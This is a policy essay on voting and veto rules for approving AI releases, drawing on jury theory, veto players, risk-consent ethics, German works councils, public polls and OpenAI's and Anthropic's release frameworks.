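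Adding a fourth reviewer who ran a separate test, and missed 20% of unsafe systems for unrelated reasons, would cut false approvals to about 2% for the same rise in false blocks. Shared mistakes also weaken the case for unanimity among people who read the same evidence. With those mistakes, requiring all three approvals beats requiring two of three only when L is above about 74, rather than 23. A company deciding whom to add to a release committee should therefore ask what the new member will examine that the others have not.

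### Voting against one's own evidence

Reviewers may also have a reason to hide what they think. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer made this argument about juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). In a release decision, deploying a system corresponds to convicting a defendant, and a false approval, which deploys an unsafe system, corresponds to convicting an innocent one.

Suppose six reviewers each initially think a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and each then gets independent private evidence that is right 70% of the time. One reviewer's evidence suggests the system is unsafe. If approval must be unanimous, that reviewer's vote changes the outcome only when the other five approve. If those five vote according to their own evidence, all of them have evidence that the system is safe. One of those five pieces of evidence offsets the reviewer's own, and the other four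 bring the odds that the system is safe to (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. A reviewer who thinks releasing an unsafe system is as bad as blocking a safe one should therefore approve.

Not everybody can reason this way, because five approvals would then carry no information. In equilibrium, where each reviewer does the best they can given how the others vote, those with unfavourable evidence approve with a probability s that makes them indifferent between the two votes:

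0.3(0.7 + 0.3s)⁵ = 0.7(0.3 + 0.7s)⁵

The solution is s ≈ 0.65. Those with favourable evidence always approve. For the six reviewers the results are:

| Rule and behaviour | False approvals | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, everyone honest | 0.07% | 88.2% |
| Unanimity, strategic voting | 18.6% | 48.5% |
| Four of six, everyone honest | 7.0% | 25.6% |

When panel members vote strategically, requiring unanimity leads to more false approvals and more false rejections than requiring a four-vote majority. Under unanimity, the false approval rate rises towards 23% as the panel grows.

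How far this applies to dangerous AI systems depends on the reviewers' priorities. A reviewer who regards a false approval as 50 times worse than a false block will refuse even when the odds are 30 to 1 that the system is safe. In the earlier three-reviewer example, a lone dissenter faces odds of 23 to 1, and 23 is also the value of L above which unanimity is the best rule. Reviewers therefore have an incentive to approve against their own evidence when a company requires unanimity but they care less about accidents than would justify that rule. Product managers with a vote on the committee would be an obvious example.

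Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the theory in the laboratory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Groups of three or six people had to decide whether the experimenters had picked a red or a blue jar. Each person privately drew a ball whose colour matched the jar 70% of the time, and the group then voted by majority or under a rule that required unanimity for one of the colours. Some groups held a straw poll first.

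Some people voted against their own evidence. When conviction required a unanimous vote and there was no straw poll, the theory predicted that 31% of people whose evidence pointed to innocence would vote to convict in groups of three, and 65% in groups of six. In the experiment, 36% and 48% did.

The prediction about outcomes failed, however, because the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. The theory predicts this for groups of three (14% under unanimity against 22% under majority rule), but it predicts the opposite for groups of six (19% against 7%). The results differed partly because people in the larger groups voted strategically less often than the theory predicted. If 48% of those with evidence of innocence vote to convict, and everyone with evidence of guilt does, a group of six under unanimity convicts an innocent defendant only 6.5%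 of the time. Mistakes matter too, since a few mistaken votes to convict can complete a majority, whereas under unanimity a single correct vote to acquit prevents a conviction. Guarnaschelli and colleagues explain both the individual votes and the group results with quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes err.

Discussion also changes the theory. Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds either communication among the jurors or the possibility of a mistrial, and identifies conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium. When jurors vote honestly in these versions, unanimity performs better than any other rule. For a release committee, the equivalent of a mistrial would be to send a divided case back for more testing, so that a refusal is no longer final. Feddersen was less hopeful about discussion,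 remarking in Chen's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002) that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

On balance, the experiment supports requiring unanimity to guard against false approvals, at least in small groups. But it also gives a reason to have reviewers record their findings before they learn how others will vote. The company learns more from a safety officer who reports a problem, even while noting that the others seem satisfied, than from one who simply signs.

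### Evidence from mutual funds

Field evidence is scarce because organisations seldom track what became of the projects they turned down. Mutual funds are an exception, because they must publish their holdings and anyone can look up how the shares they did not buy performed. Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, studied 153,457 purchases by 609 American stock funds between late 2004 and early 2007. According to descriptions by the research firm Morningstar, 324 of the funds had a single manager, 233 required all their managers to agree, and 52 let several managers each buy shares independently.

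Csaszar counted a purchase as an error if the share then did worse than the average of those the fund could have bought, and counted failing to buy a better-than-average share as an error of omission. To compare funds that invest in different markets, Csaszar measured each one against 100,000 random portfolios drawn from the same shares.

The results went in the direction that Sah and Stiglitz's model predicts. Funds with independent managers bought an average of 26 different shares a quarter, compared with 16 for funds that required agreement. The funds with independent managers also made more bad purchases, by roughly 0.15 to 0.18 standard deviations of the random portfolios' results, and missed fewer good ones, by a similar amount. Funds with a single manager fell in between, but their results were not reliably distinguishable from those of funds that required agreement.

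Csaszar also found that the two errors added up to about the same total under every structure, and that this total was no better than random selection would give. Changing the approval rule only traded one error for the other. This is roughly what to expect when reviewers can barely tell good from bad, as with share prices, and the same could happen with AI risks that nobody yet knows how to test. If b is nearly as high as g, extra vetoes mostly reduce the number of releases.

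The study has limits as a guide to AI. Nobody assigned structures to funds at random, and structure alone explained less than 1% of the variation in either kind of error. Fewer than 1% of funds required more than one approval but less than unanimity, so Csaszar could not test rules such as two of three. Unlike the release of a dangerous AI system, a bad share purchase is also small and soon visible, and it costs a fund about as much as missing a good one.

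### Vetoes protect whatever is already in place

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist Tsebelis (1995) defines a "veto player" as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Tsebelis's later book, *Veto Players*, argues that large changes to the status quo become harder as the number of veto players grows or their preferences move further apart.

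The number of people who must approve a decision can matter less than how far apart their preferences are. Suppose a company rates the safeguards on a model it already sells at 4 out of 10. The head of product would like 6 and the head of safety 9, and each will accept any level closer to their ideal than the present one. They can agree on anything between 4 and 8. Giving a veto to the head of legal, who would like 7, doesn't change that range, but giving one to a sales director who would like 3 makes every improvement impossible, because the director prefers the present safeguards to any stronger ones.

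Vetoes preserve the status quo, which before a release means that the public doesn't have the model. After a release, vetoes over changes keep the model as it is, including its faults. A rule that requires five signatures for any change can therefore delay both the release of a dangerous system and its later repair.

A related argument is that too many vetoes can leave valuable things unused. *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998), by the law professor Michael Heller, describes Moscow shops that stood empty in the 1990s while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. So many people and agencies held rights over each shop that it was hard to get everyone's permission to use it. Heller called this an anticommons because it is the opposite of a commons, where too many people may use a resource and nobody may keep them out.

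James Buchanan and Yong Yoon put the idea into mathematical form in *Symmetric Tragedies* (2000). In a simple version, n owners each charge a fee for permission to use something, and the share of possible users who go ahead is 1 minus the total fee. Each owner picks the fee that brings in the most money, which is 1/(n + 1). The total fee is then n/(n + 1), and only 1/(n + 1) of the possible users go ahead. With one owner, 75% of the possible value remains, compared with 56% with two owners and 31% with five. Each owner acts reasonably but ignores the income that the others lose when a higher fee drives users away.

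In a company, a reviewer who can veto a proposal usually asks for a condition in return for approval, such as another month of testing, a restriction on customers or a budget for the reviewer's own department. Csaszar cites two firms with heavy internal review. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, often reviewed a proposed product more than 40 times before the chief executive saw it, and IBM in its mainframe years let any department veto a project started anywhere in the firm. If each of 40 reviews can kill a proposal and a good proposal has a 98% chance of passing each one, only 45% of good proposals will pass them all.

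The anticommons argument has less force against safety vetoes than against ownership rights. It counts every lost use as a waste and leaves out the harm a use may do to others. Reviewers who gain nothing from the conditions they set also have less reason to add many. Where the problem does arise, a company can have its veto holders agree on a single list of conditions, since five owners who set one fee together would behave like a single owner.

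### When any one developer can release

Rules inside a company may matter little if its competitors can release the same thing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several parties who can each take a step that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for the world, but they estimate the step's value differently, and the most optimistic one acts. One example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but hadn't, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

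In the model, an action has a true value V, and each party estimates it with a random error that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each party acts if its own estimate is positive. When V is −1, a single party wrongly acts 16% of the time. The chance that at least one party wrongly acts is about 50% with four parties and 58% with five. These are the same odds as under a rule that lets any one party approve the action, although nobody chose that rule.

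Strict internal review helps a good deal here. Suppose five developers are each considering the same unsafe release and make their errors independently. If each relies on one reviewer of the kind described earlier, the chance that at least one releases it is 67%. Requiring approval from two of three reviewers at every company lowers this to 42%, and requiring it from all three lowers it to 3.9%. Unanimity usually blocks more safe releases, but that matters little to the public in this case, because the chance that all five companies would block a safe release is only 0.15%. Each company still loses out when it blocks its own safe release, so it has a reason to choose a looser rule than the public would want. Most of the benefit of strict review also disappears if all five rely on the same flawed test.

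Bostrom and colleagues suggest that parties in this position share their evidence and reasoning, or raise their own standards for acting without talking to each other. Each party should ask what the action is probably worth given that everyone else has decided against it. If true values and errors both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best policy is to act only on an estimate above 0.54 when there are two parties, or above 1 when there are four. Bostrom and colleagues call the general duty to hold back in this way the principle of conformity.

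*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the principle and quotes a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly support it. People who acted against a consensus have sometimes been right, and a group can share a bias that one dissenter escapes. The model excludes shared bias because it assumes that errors are independent and centred on the truth. In commercial AI, though, the more obvious departure from the model is a bias towards release, because the developer that acts collects the revenue. This bias strengthens the case for restraint. Using marginal risk as a measure strengthens it too, because once one developer has released a dangerous ability, the others can truthfully report that their own models add little risk.

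The same paper notes that the curse also works in reverse, when any one party can block an action that needs everyone's agreement. Its examples include treaties that every signatory must ratify and the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. In these cases the party with the most pessimistic estimate decides, so the group acts too rarely. Requiring all developers to agree before any of them may release a system would replace a bias toward release with a bias against it.

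### When blocking is not the safe default

Most arguments for a veto depend on the assumption that refusing leaves things tolerably safe. Refusing a security patch is the clearest exception. If attackers are already using a weakness in a deployed model to make it leak hospital records, wrongly blocking the patch leaves the weakness open, and each day of delay does more harm.

The table of split votes still applies if L is now the harm from installing a faulty patch divided by the harm from leaving the weakness open. With one passing vote and two refusals, there are 0.63 sound patches for each faulty one. If leaving the weakness open is more than about 1.6 times as bad as installing a faulty patch, the company should install the patch even on that vote, so any one of the three reviewers should be able to approve it. Requiring all three approvals would hold up 27% of sound patches, and if the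 reviewers worked one after another and took two days each, even a patch they all approved would take six days.

If any one of three officers can shut a model down in an emergency, all three must in effect consent to keep it running. This is a good rule when a shutdown does little harm, as it might for a model that writes advertisements. But mistakenly shutting down a model that schedules hospital operations could injure patients, so it may be wiser to let one officer pause part of the service while waiting for a second to confirm the decision.

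A product team could abuse a fast route for repairs by describing a new release as a patch. An update that closes a weakness may also make the model better at something dangerous. The company can limit the route to reversible changes that add no new abilities, and have the full committee examine each one afterwards. If it cannot separate the repair from the new abilities, it has to compare the harm from the existing weakness with the risk of the whole update. The urgency of the repair does not justify releasing the whole update on a single approval.

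## Whether people exposed to a risk should be able to refuse it

Most of the reviewers considered so far answer to the company that wants the release, but a dangerous model can hurt people who have no connection with that company. If exposing them to danger without their consent wrongs them, someone outside the company may need the power to veto the release on their behalf.

### The argument from consent

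The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Imposing a risk of serious harm on people without their consent wrongs them, unless something justifies it.
2. Releasing some AI systems imposes such a risk on people outside the developer and its customers.
3. The developer cannot consent for those people.
4. Therefore someone who speaks for them must agree before the release.

A risk alone can seem enough to wrong somebody. Suppose a man aims a revolver with one loaded chamber at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger, but the gun doesn't fire. Most people would say that he wronged the stranger, even if the stranger never finds out. This case is easy because the man has no excuse. In ordinary life, whether something justifies the risk matters much more, because nearly everything people do is slightly dangerous to somebody.

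Releasing a model that writes advertisements probably doesn't impose a serious risk on outsiders, but releasing one that could help somebody make a pathogen does, although the danger to any single person may be minute. Suppose a release has a one in ten thousand chance of leading to a pandemic that kills a million people, and that everyone in a world of eight billion is equally likely to be killed. The expected toll is 100 deaths, yet each person's chance of dying is about one in 80 million. Someone who asks only whether the release wrongs any particular individual could easily conclude that it wrongs nobody.

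The most secure premise is that a developer cannot consent for outsiders. Valid consent in medicine requires enough capacity, information and freedom from pressure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. A bystander who has never heard of the model has given no consent. A user who accepts the terms of service may have accepted some risk for themselves, but not for their neighbours. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2018) sorts the people a decision concerns into those exposed to the risk, those who benefit and those who decide, and looks for troubling combinations of these roles. A developer decides and benefits, while many bystanders are only exposed to the risk.

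The step to the conclusion is less secure. If each of a million people independently had a 99.999% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree would be about 1 in 22,000, so asking everyone is impractical. A representative avoids this problem but doesn't supply consent, because the representative's agreement also binds people who object. And if something other than consent can justify a risk, as the argument itself allows, the representative may be unnecessary. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on which justifications are good enough.

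### The paralysis objection

Driving endangers pedestrians, and lighting a gas stove endangers the neighbours. If people have a right not to be put at risk without their consent, then nobody may do either without the consent of everyone endangered. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways for people who believe in such a right to avoid this conclusion.

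One proposal is to set a threshold of probability below which a risk violates nobody's rights. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* objects that nobody has proposed a credible way to derive the threshold, and that setting one without considering the benefits is implausible. Thresholds also work badly for risks spread across many people. The pandemic example would fall far below a threshold of one in a million per person, and even 80 such releases, together causing 8,000 expected deaths, would only just reach it.

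The other option is to let people infringe the right if they pay compensation. Robert Nozick found two difficulties with this idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If risk-takers compensate only the people they injure, those who were afraid but escaped injury get nothing. If they pay victims only enough to cover the loss, they keep the whole gain from a bargain that the victims had no chance to negotiate.

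Paying everybody in advance would deal with the fear. At $10 million per life, each person in the pandemic example would be owed about 12 cents, for a total of $1 billion. But delivering the payments would cost more than the payments, and drivers who owed every pedestrian a fraction of a cent would still be unable to drive. A developer could instead pay the billion into a public fund, but someone would still have to estimate the odds and set the price, and that should not be the developer.

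Hansson keeps the right but changes what can override it. In his view, everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning one that holds unless something outweighs it. An exposure is acceptable if it belongs to an equitable social practice of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. The man with the revolver is not part of any such practice. Driving roughly qualifies, because pedestrians also ride buses and receive deliveries, and licences and compulsory insurance spread the burdens reasonably well.

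Whether an AI release qualifies depends heavily on how one describes the practice. If the practice is releasing this model, a farmer who never goes online bears the same pandemic risk as the developer's customers and gets almost nothing for it. If the practice is developing new technology, the farmer gains from vaccines and cheaper goods, and almost any release would qualify. The narrow description seems fairer when a safer version would provide most of the same benefits, because the farmer gains nothing from the extra risk.

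Hansson's criterion supports less than the consent argument claimed. It doesn't give anyone a veto, because a release can be fair to people who would have refused it. But a developer that expects to profit from a release is a poor judge of whether that release treats others equitably, so the criterion does support having someone independent make that judgment instead of relying on an internal sign-off.

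### Who could speak for the people exposed

| Candidate | Claim to speak for them | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Elected government | Voters choose it and can remove it | Votes from foreigners and future generations, and distance from an industry it may want to promote |
| Courts | Judges are independent and hear individual claims | The power to act before somebody sues, which is often after the harm |
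| Trustees | They can have a legal duty to put the public first | Any way for the public to choose or dismiss them |
| Citizens' panels | Members picked by lot resemble the population | Legal authority, and anyone to answer to afterwards |
| Unions | Members elect the leaders, who know the workplace | A mandate from anyone outside the workforce |

An elected government has the best claim to a veto over risks that stay within its borders. A pandemic would cross them, and Americans are only about 4% of the world's population, so a veto held by the American government would leave most of the people exposed without a vote. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents held developers most responsible for dealing with AI risks, but also rated the responsibility of governments, regulators and standards bodies at a median of 4 to 5 out of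 5 for most kinds of risk. One expert thought such bodies essential to "broker the relationship" between developers and the people affected until the developers' incentives match the public interest. That role requires the trust of the people affected, which is scarce according to CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*.

Citizens' panels might do better at setting the tolerable level of risk than at judging particular models, because they could hardly reconvene for every release. A panel could spend several weekends on whether a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a pandemic is ever acceptable, and its answer would remain useful for years.

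### The veto of German works councils

German employees already hold a veto over a narrow class of technology, through works councils, the committees that employees elect to represent them in a workplace. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council "co-determination" over technical devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees", in the English translation published by the Federal Ministry of Justice. The employer therefore needs the council's agreement. Courts read "designed to" as "able to", so the employer's intentions don't matter, as Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel and colleagues (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung*, a guide from the digital industry association Bitkom, explain. The procedure has several steps:

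1. The employer tells the council in good time about planned technology and working methods, including any use of AI, hands over the necessary documents and discusses the effects on employees.
2. The council may call in an expert. For AI the law presumes that it needs one, although the two sides must still agree on the person and the cost, or ask a labour court to settle the matter.
3. The two sides negotiate, and normally write the result into a works agreement.
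4. If they cannot agree, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and both accept an independent chair or have the labour court appoint one. The members vote without the chair at first. If they tie, they resume discussion and the chair votes too.
5. The committee's award replaces the missing agreement. Either side then has two weeks to challenge it in court for exceeding the committee's powers.

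The employer may not use the device until the works council consents or the committee makes an award. The employer pays for the committee, and if one side fails to turn up, the remaining members decide. In a case that reached the Bundesarbeitsgericht (2024), Germany's Federal Labour Court, a works council asked for an order barring the use of headsets until it consented or the committee made an award.

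A works council can refuse a monitoring system, but a body that neither side controls can override the refusal. If that body's members vote in blocs, its chair decides. The council cannot use the same right to demand a monitoring system, so the law firm Noerr describes it as a right of defence in *Can the works council act as an employer?* (2021).

Gehrmann and colleagues say that the rule will regularly cover stand-alone AI systems and AI built into other software, and cite Microsoft's Copilot as a tool that triggers the council's rights. The rule may not cover ChatGPT used in a web browser. According to the law firm FGvW, a works council went to the Hamburg Labour Court to make its employer prohibit AI tools until the two had concluded an agreement, and take its AI guidelines off the intranet. The council lost in January 2024, and another law firm, SKW Schwarz, reports that one reason was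 that the employer had not installed the tools on its own systems. The employees used private accounts at their own expense. Littler, also a law firm, expects a different assessment where the company provides the accounts.

A works council's veto covers much less than the whole risk of an AI tool. In December 2024 a higher labour court in Hesse held that the veto does not extend to data protection as such, so a council cannot use it to insist on, for example, when the employer deletes personal data. A belief that a chatbot was giving customers dangerous advice would not be a ground for refusal either.

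The representatives' agreement does not settle everything for the individual, either. The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (2017) concerned a works agreement under which an employer would record and analyse individual work steps throughout the day. The court treated this as a serious intrusion on the employees' personal rights, despite the agreement. The same limit ought to apply to anyone who accepts the risks of an AI system on the public's behalf.

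Evidence on the rule's effects comes mostly from interested parties. The law firm Luther, which takes the employers' side, complains that the case law covers every piece of software and that some councils obstruct on principle. CMS, another law firm, reports in *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* that the label "artificial intelligence" often provokes resistance to useful functions. The German union federation DGB wants clearer co-determination rules, but its newsletter *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026) acknowledges that reliable studies of AI's effects on workplaces are rare. Councils can also be too weak. The EU agency Eurofound found that councils in Austria did not fully use their rights over electronic surveillance, often because they lacked expertise.

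Many disputes end in an agreement. For example, a works council consented to a module called "vehicle condition" from 1 May 2026 in a settlement recorded by the labour court in Hanover (Arbeitsgericht Hannover, 2026). Disputes that go to court can last for years. A conciliation committee issued an award on video surveillance in September 2010, and the Bundesarbeitsgericht (2012) struck it down more than two years later because the committee had exceeded its powers. In April 2025, a Hamburg court barred an employer from carrying out another award, made in April 2023, and the Bundesarbeitsgericht later lifted that bar. The litigation over recording work steps took more than four years from the first judgment to the last. These are the slowest cases and a poor guide to the usual delay, but an AI developer might replace a model several times in two years.

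The arrangement depends on three conditions: the employees of a workplace are a known group, they can hold an election, and the employer that wants the technology pays for the dispute. The people a pathogen might reach meet none of these conditions. A hospital's staff meet them, and its patients could meet some of them if the law required the hospital to set up and fund a patients' council.

### Whom the public wants to decide

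American polls show wide support for letting someone outside the company stop a dangerous release, but much less agreement about who. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 81% of 1,690 adults supported letting the federal government block a system's release "if it is found to pose a risk". The question had no "unsure" option and left open who would make the finding. When Verasight asked who should have the final say in safety disputes in general, and included an "unsure" option, 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies and 35% were unsure. Support for the government was almost the same among Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%).

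The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely voters the same month (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Of these, 65% preferred that companies "be required to submit" their most advanced models for government safety review before release, and 22% preferred voluntary review. The question left out what would happen to a model that did badly, so support for required review isn't necessarily support for a veto. In the institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, support for oversight ranges from 59% to 78% depending on how the question framed it.

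The list of options a poll offers matters at least as much. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI. The technology industry came first with 28%, ahead of state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). The industry led only because the poll split government into three options, which together drew 61%.

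Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 whom they "would trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who picked a form of oversight, more than half chose a multinational or a public–private partnership. Neither their list of answers nor Fox's included a citizens' panel or a union, so the results cannot show whether people would want one.

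Respondents may also answer differently when the question concerns how customers use a model. ITIF, a technology think tank, surveyed 1,976 adults for *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. A person can consistently want a company to be able to refuse a military customer and the government to be able to refuse the company.

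In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that few Americans think either major party has an advantage on the issue. The polls show more public support for a government veto than for leaving the decision to companies, but they surveyed only Americans, and a majority in a poll doesn't amount to consent by the minority.

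### Objections to a veto for outsiders

Outsiders may know too little to use a veto well. The committee in the earlier examples, which requires two of three approvals, lets through 10.4% of unsafe systems and blocks 2.8% of safe ones. If a public representative must also agree but can barely tell safe systems from unsafe ones, passing 60% of the safe and 50% of the unsafe, false approvals fall to 5.2% but false blocks rise to about 42%. If the representative has an independent expert and judges as well as the other reviewers, false approvals fall to 2.1% and false blocks are 12.5%. The German presumption that a works council needs an expert on AI is therefore worth copying.

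Lack of expertise also doesn't make the public's caution irrational. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that experts sometimes make mistakes, and that for a non-expert the chance of such a mistake may be the largest part of the risk. If a developer's staff put the odds of a disaster at one in ten million, but there is a 1% chance that their method is wrong and the true odds are one in a thousand, the overall odds are about one in 100,000. A representative can sensibly ask about that 1% without repeating the staff's calculation.

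A harder objection is that a veto can harm people who would gain from the release. Suppose the model in the pandemic example would also help doctors save 300 lives. Blocking it would prevent 100 expected deaths but allow 300 others, and those patients have not consented to the block. One reply is that withholding a product imposes no risk. This is reasonable when a developer decides not to sell, but less so when a third party stops the developer from supplying a hospital that wants the model.

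Nozick thought that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety should compensate those the ban disadvantages, such as someone with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive. For the patients, compensation might mean access to the model through supervised hospitals while the general release stays blocked.

The objection also affects the instructions a representative should have. A representative whose only task was to protect people from the model would have to block every release that carried any risk, including many that those people would want. The German conciliation committee, by contrast, must consider the interests of both the business and its employees. A public representative with a similarly broad mandate would count the 300 lives as well as the 100, and would refuse general release only if hospital access or another safer route could save most of those patients.

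## Approval by safety staff and executives inside the developer

The developer's safety staff and executives are usually the first people to weigh the risks and benefits to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic publish enough of their rules for outsiders to follow the decision from initial testing to final approval. At OpenAI, safety staff advise and the chief executive decides, while at Anthropic a safety officer shares the decision.

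### OpenAI's procedure

The main rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). When it published its governance framework for regulators in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the older document was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Preparedness Framework* covers only "severe harm", which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three routes to such harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

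Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model would significantly increase an existing danger, for instance by helping a novice make a known pathogen. A Critical model would create a new kind of danger, for instance by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems with no human help. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

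The decision takes several steps:

1. Staff run automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold, and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a closer study.
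3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. This sets out how severe harm could come about, which safeguard addresses each route, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains.
4. The group recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes changes, such as a narrower release.
5. "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to accept the residual risk and deploy.

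A committee of the board can then review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The Safety Advisory Group can only advise on releases. Leadership can decide without it, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster", so it can't delay a release by withholding its advice. Leadership also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs, and the members, who serve one-year terms. A member who often recommends against releases may therefore lose their place within a year without being dismissed.

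The group has more influence earlier in the process. It approves the threat models, which describe how an ability could lead to severe harm, and decides whether doubtful cases fall under the framework. These powers help determine which models are reviewed, and the framework requires no safeguards for a model that isn't reviewed. But leadership's right to make "all final decisions" could be read as letting it overrule the group here too.

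OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but gives no number for what is sufficient. The American military's standard also leaves the acceptance authority to judge what is acceptable, but it requires more senior people to accept larger risks. Under OpenAI's decision rules, the same person may accept the residual risk of both a High model and a Critical one, and the chief executive doesn't have to decide personally on Critical models.

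Leadership also controls the framework itself. As with releases, the Safety Advisory Group recommends changes and leadership decides whether to make them. OpenAI had earlier said that it would not release a model with more than "medium" risk, as Fortune (2025) reported, but the April 2025 version of the framework dropped that risk scale. Safety experts were divided over the changes. The original framework of December 2023 had also made a Preparedness team responsible for research and testing, and for reporting regularly to the group, according to OpenAI. The 2025 decision rules don't mention that team.

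The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition is easy to meet if the other developer has hardly any safeguards, so most of the protection comes from leadership's judgement about overall risk.

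Any OpenAI employee may ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation on the model's capability level and safeguards, subject to limits on very sensitive information, so an executive who releases a model against the group's advice should expect colleagues to find out. OpenAI promises to give the public its reasoning for major deployments, but it doesn't promise to publish the group's recommendation.

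### Whether Anthropic's safety officer has a veto

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, centers on a Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models did. Specialists draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy.

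They pass their decision and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that helps govern the company. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

The policy gives the "ultimate determination" to "the CEO and RSO", and also lists approval of relevant development and deployment decisions among the officer's duties. This most naturally means that both must agree, which would let the officer veto a decision the chief executive supports.

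The strength of the officer's veto is much less clear. The policy has no rule for what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree, and it does not state who appoints the officer or who may dismiss them. If the chief executive can replace the officer, a refusal might only delay the model. The officer is responsible for interpreting the policy, which would help in a dispute over whether one signature is enough, but would help less once the officer had been dismissed.

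The joint decision is weakened further because Risk Reports appear on a schedule and models come out in between. When Anthropic releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new risks. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research, so staff may be using the model before the analysis exists. The next Risk Report must explain how Anthropic made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable. The policy's only safeguard before the decision is the officer's duty to approve "relevant" decisions, and the officer judges which ones are relevant.

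| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Reports on each deployment the framework covers | Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses between |
| Who accepts the risk | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Power of safety staff over a release | Advice | Apparently a veto, held by the officer |
| Test | Safeguards sufficiently minimise severe harm | Benefits justify the remaining risk |
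| Who approves changes to the policy | Chief executive or delegate | Board, after consulting the trust |

A very useful model with mediocre safeguards might pass Anthropic's test, since large benefits can justify a large risk, but fail OpenAI's, while a model with excellent safeguards and little use might pass only OpenAI's. Anthropic's test is closer to what the definition of risk acceptance calls for, because it requires executives to state what they think the risk is worth. It also gives them more discretion, since a company will rarely judge its own product's benefits to be small.

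### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards in place. Such a promise works like a veto that no particular person holds. If a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready, work stops, and an executive who wants to continue has to change the policy first.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with case-by-case judgement. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and does not commit to following the recommendations. For example, it recommends that models that could stand in for the few experts able to design new biological weapons have protection that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat. But its own plan for such models is to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to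 more uses, and to identify the worst threats for policymakers.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, in which the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

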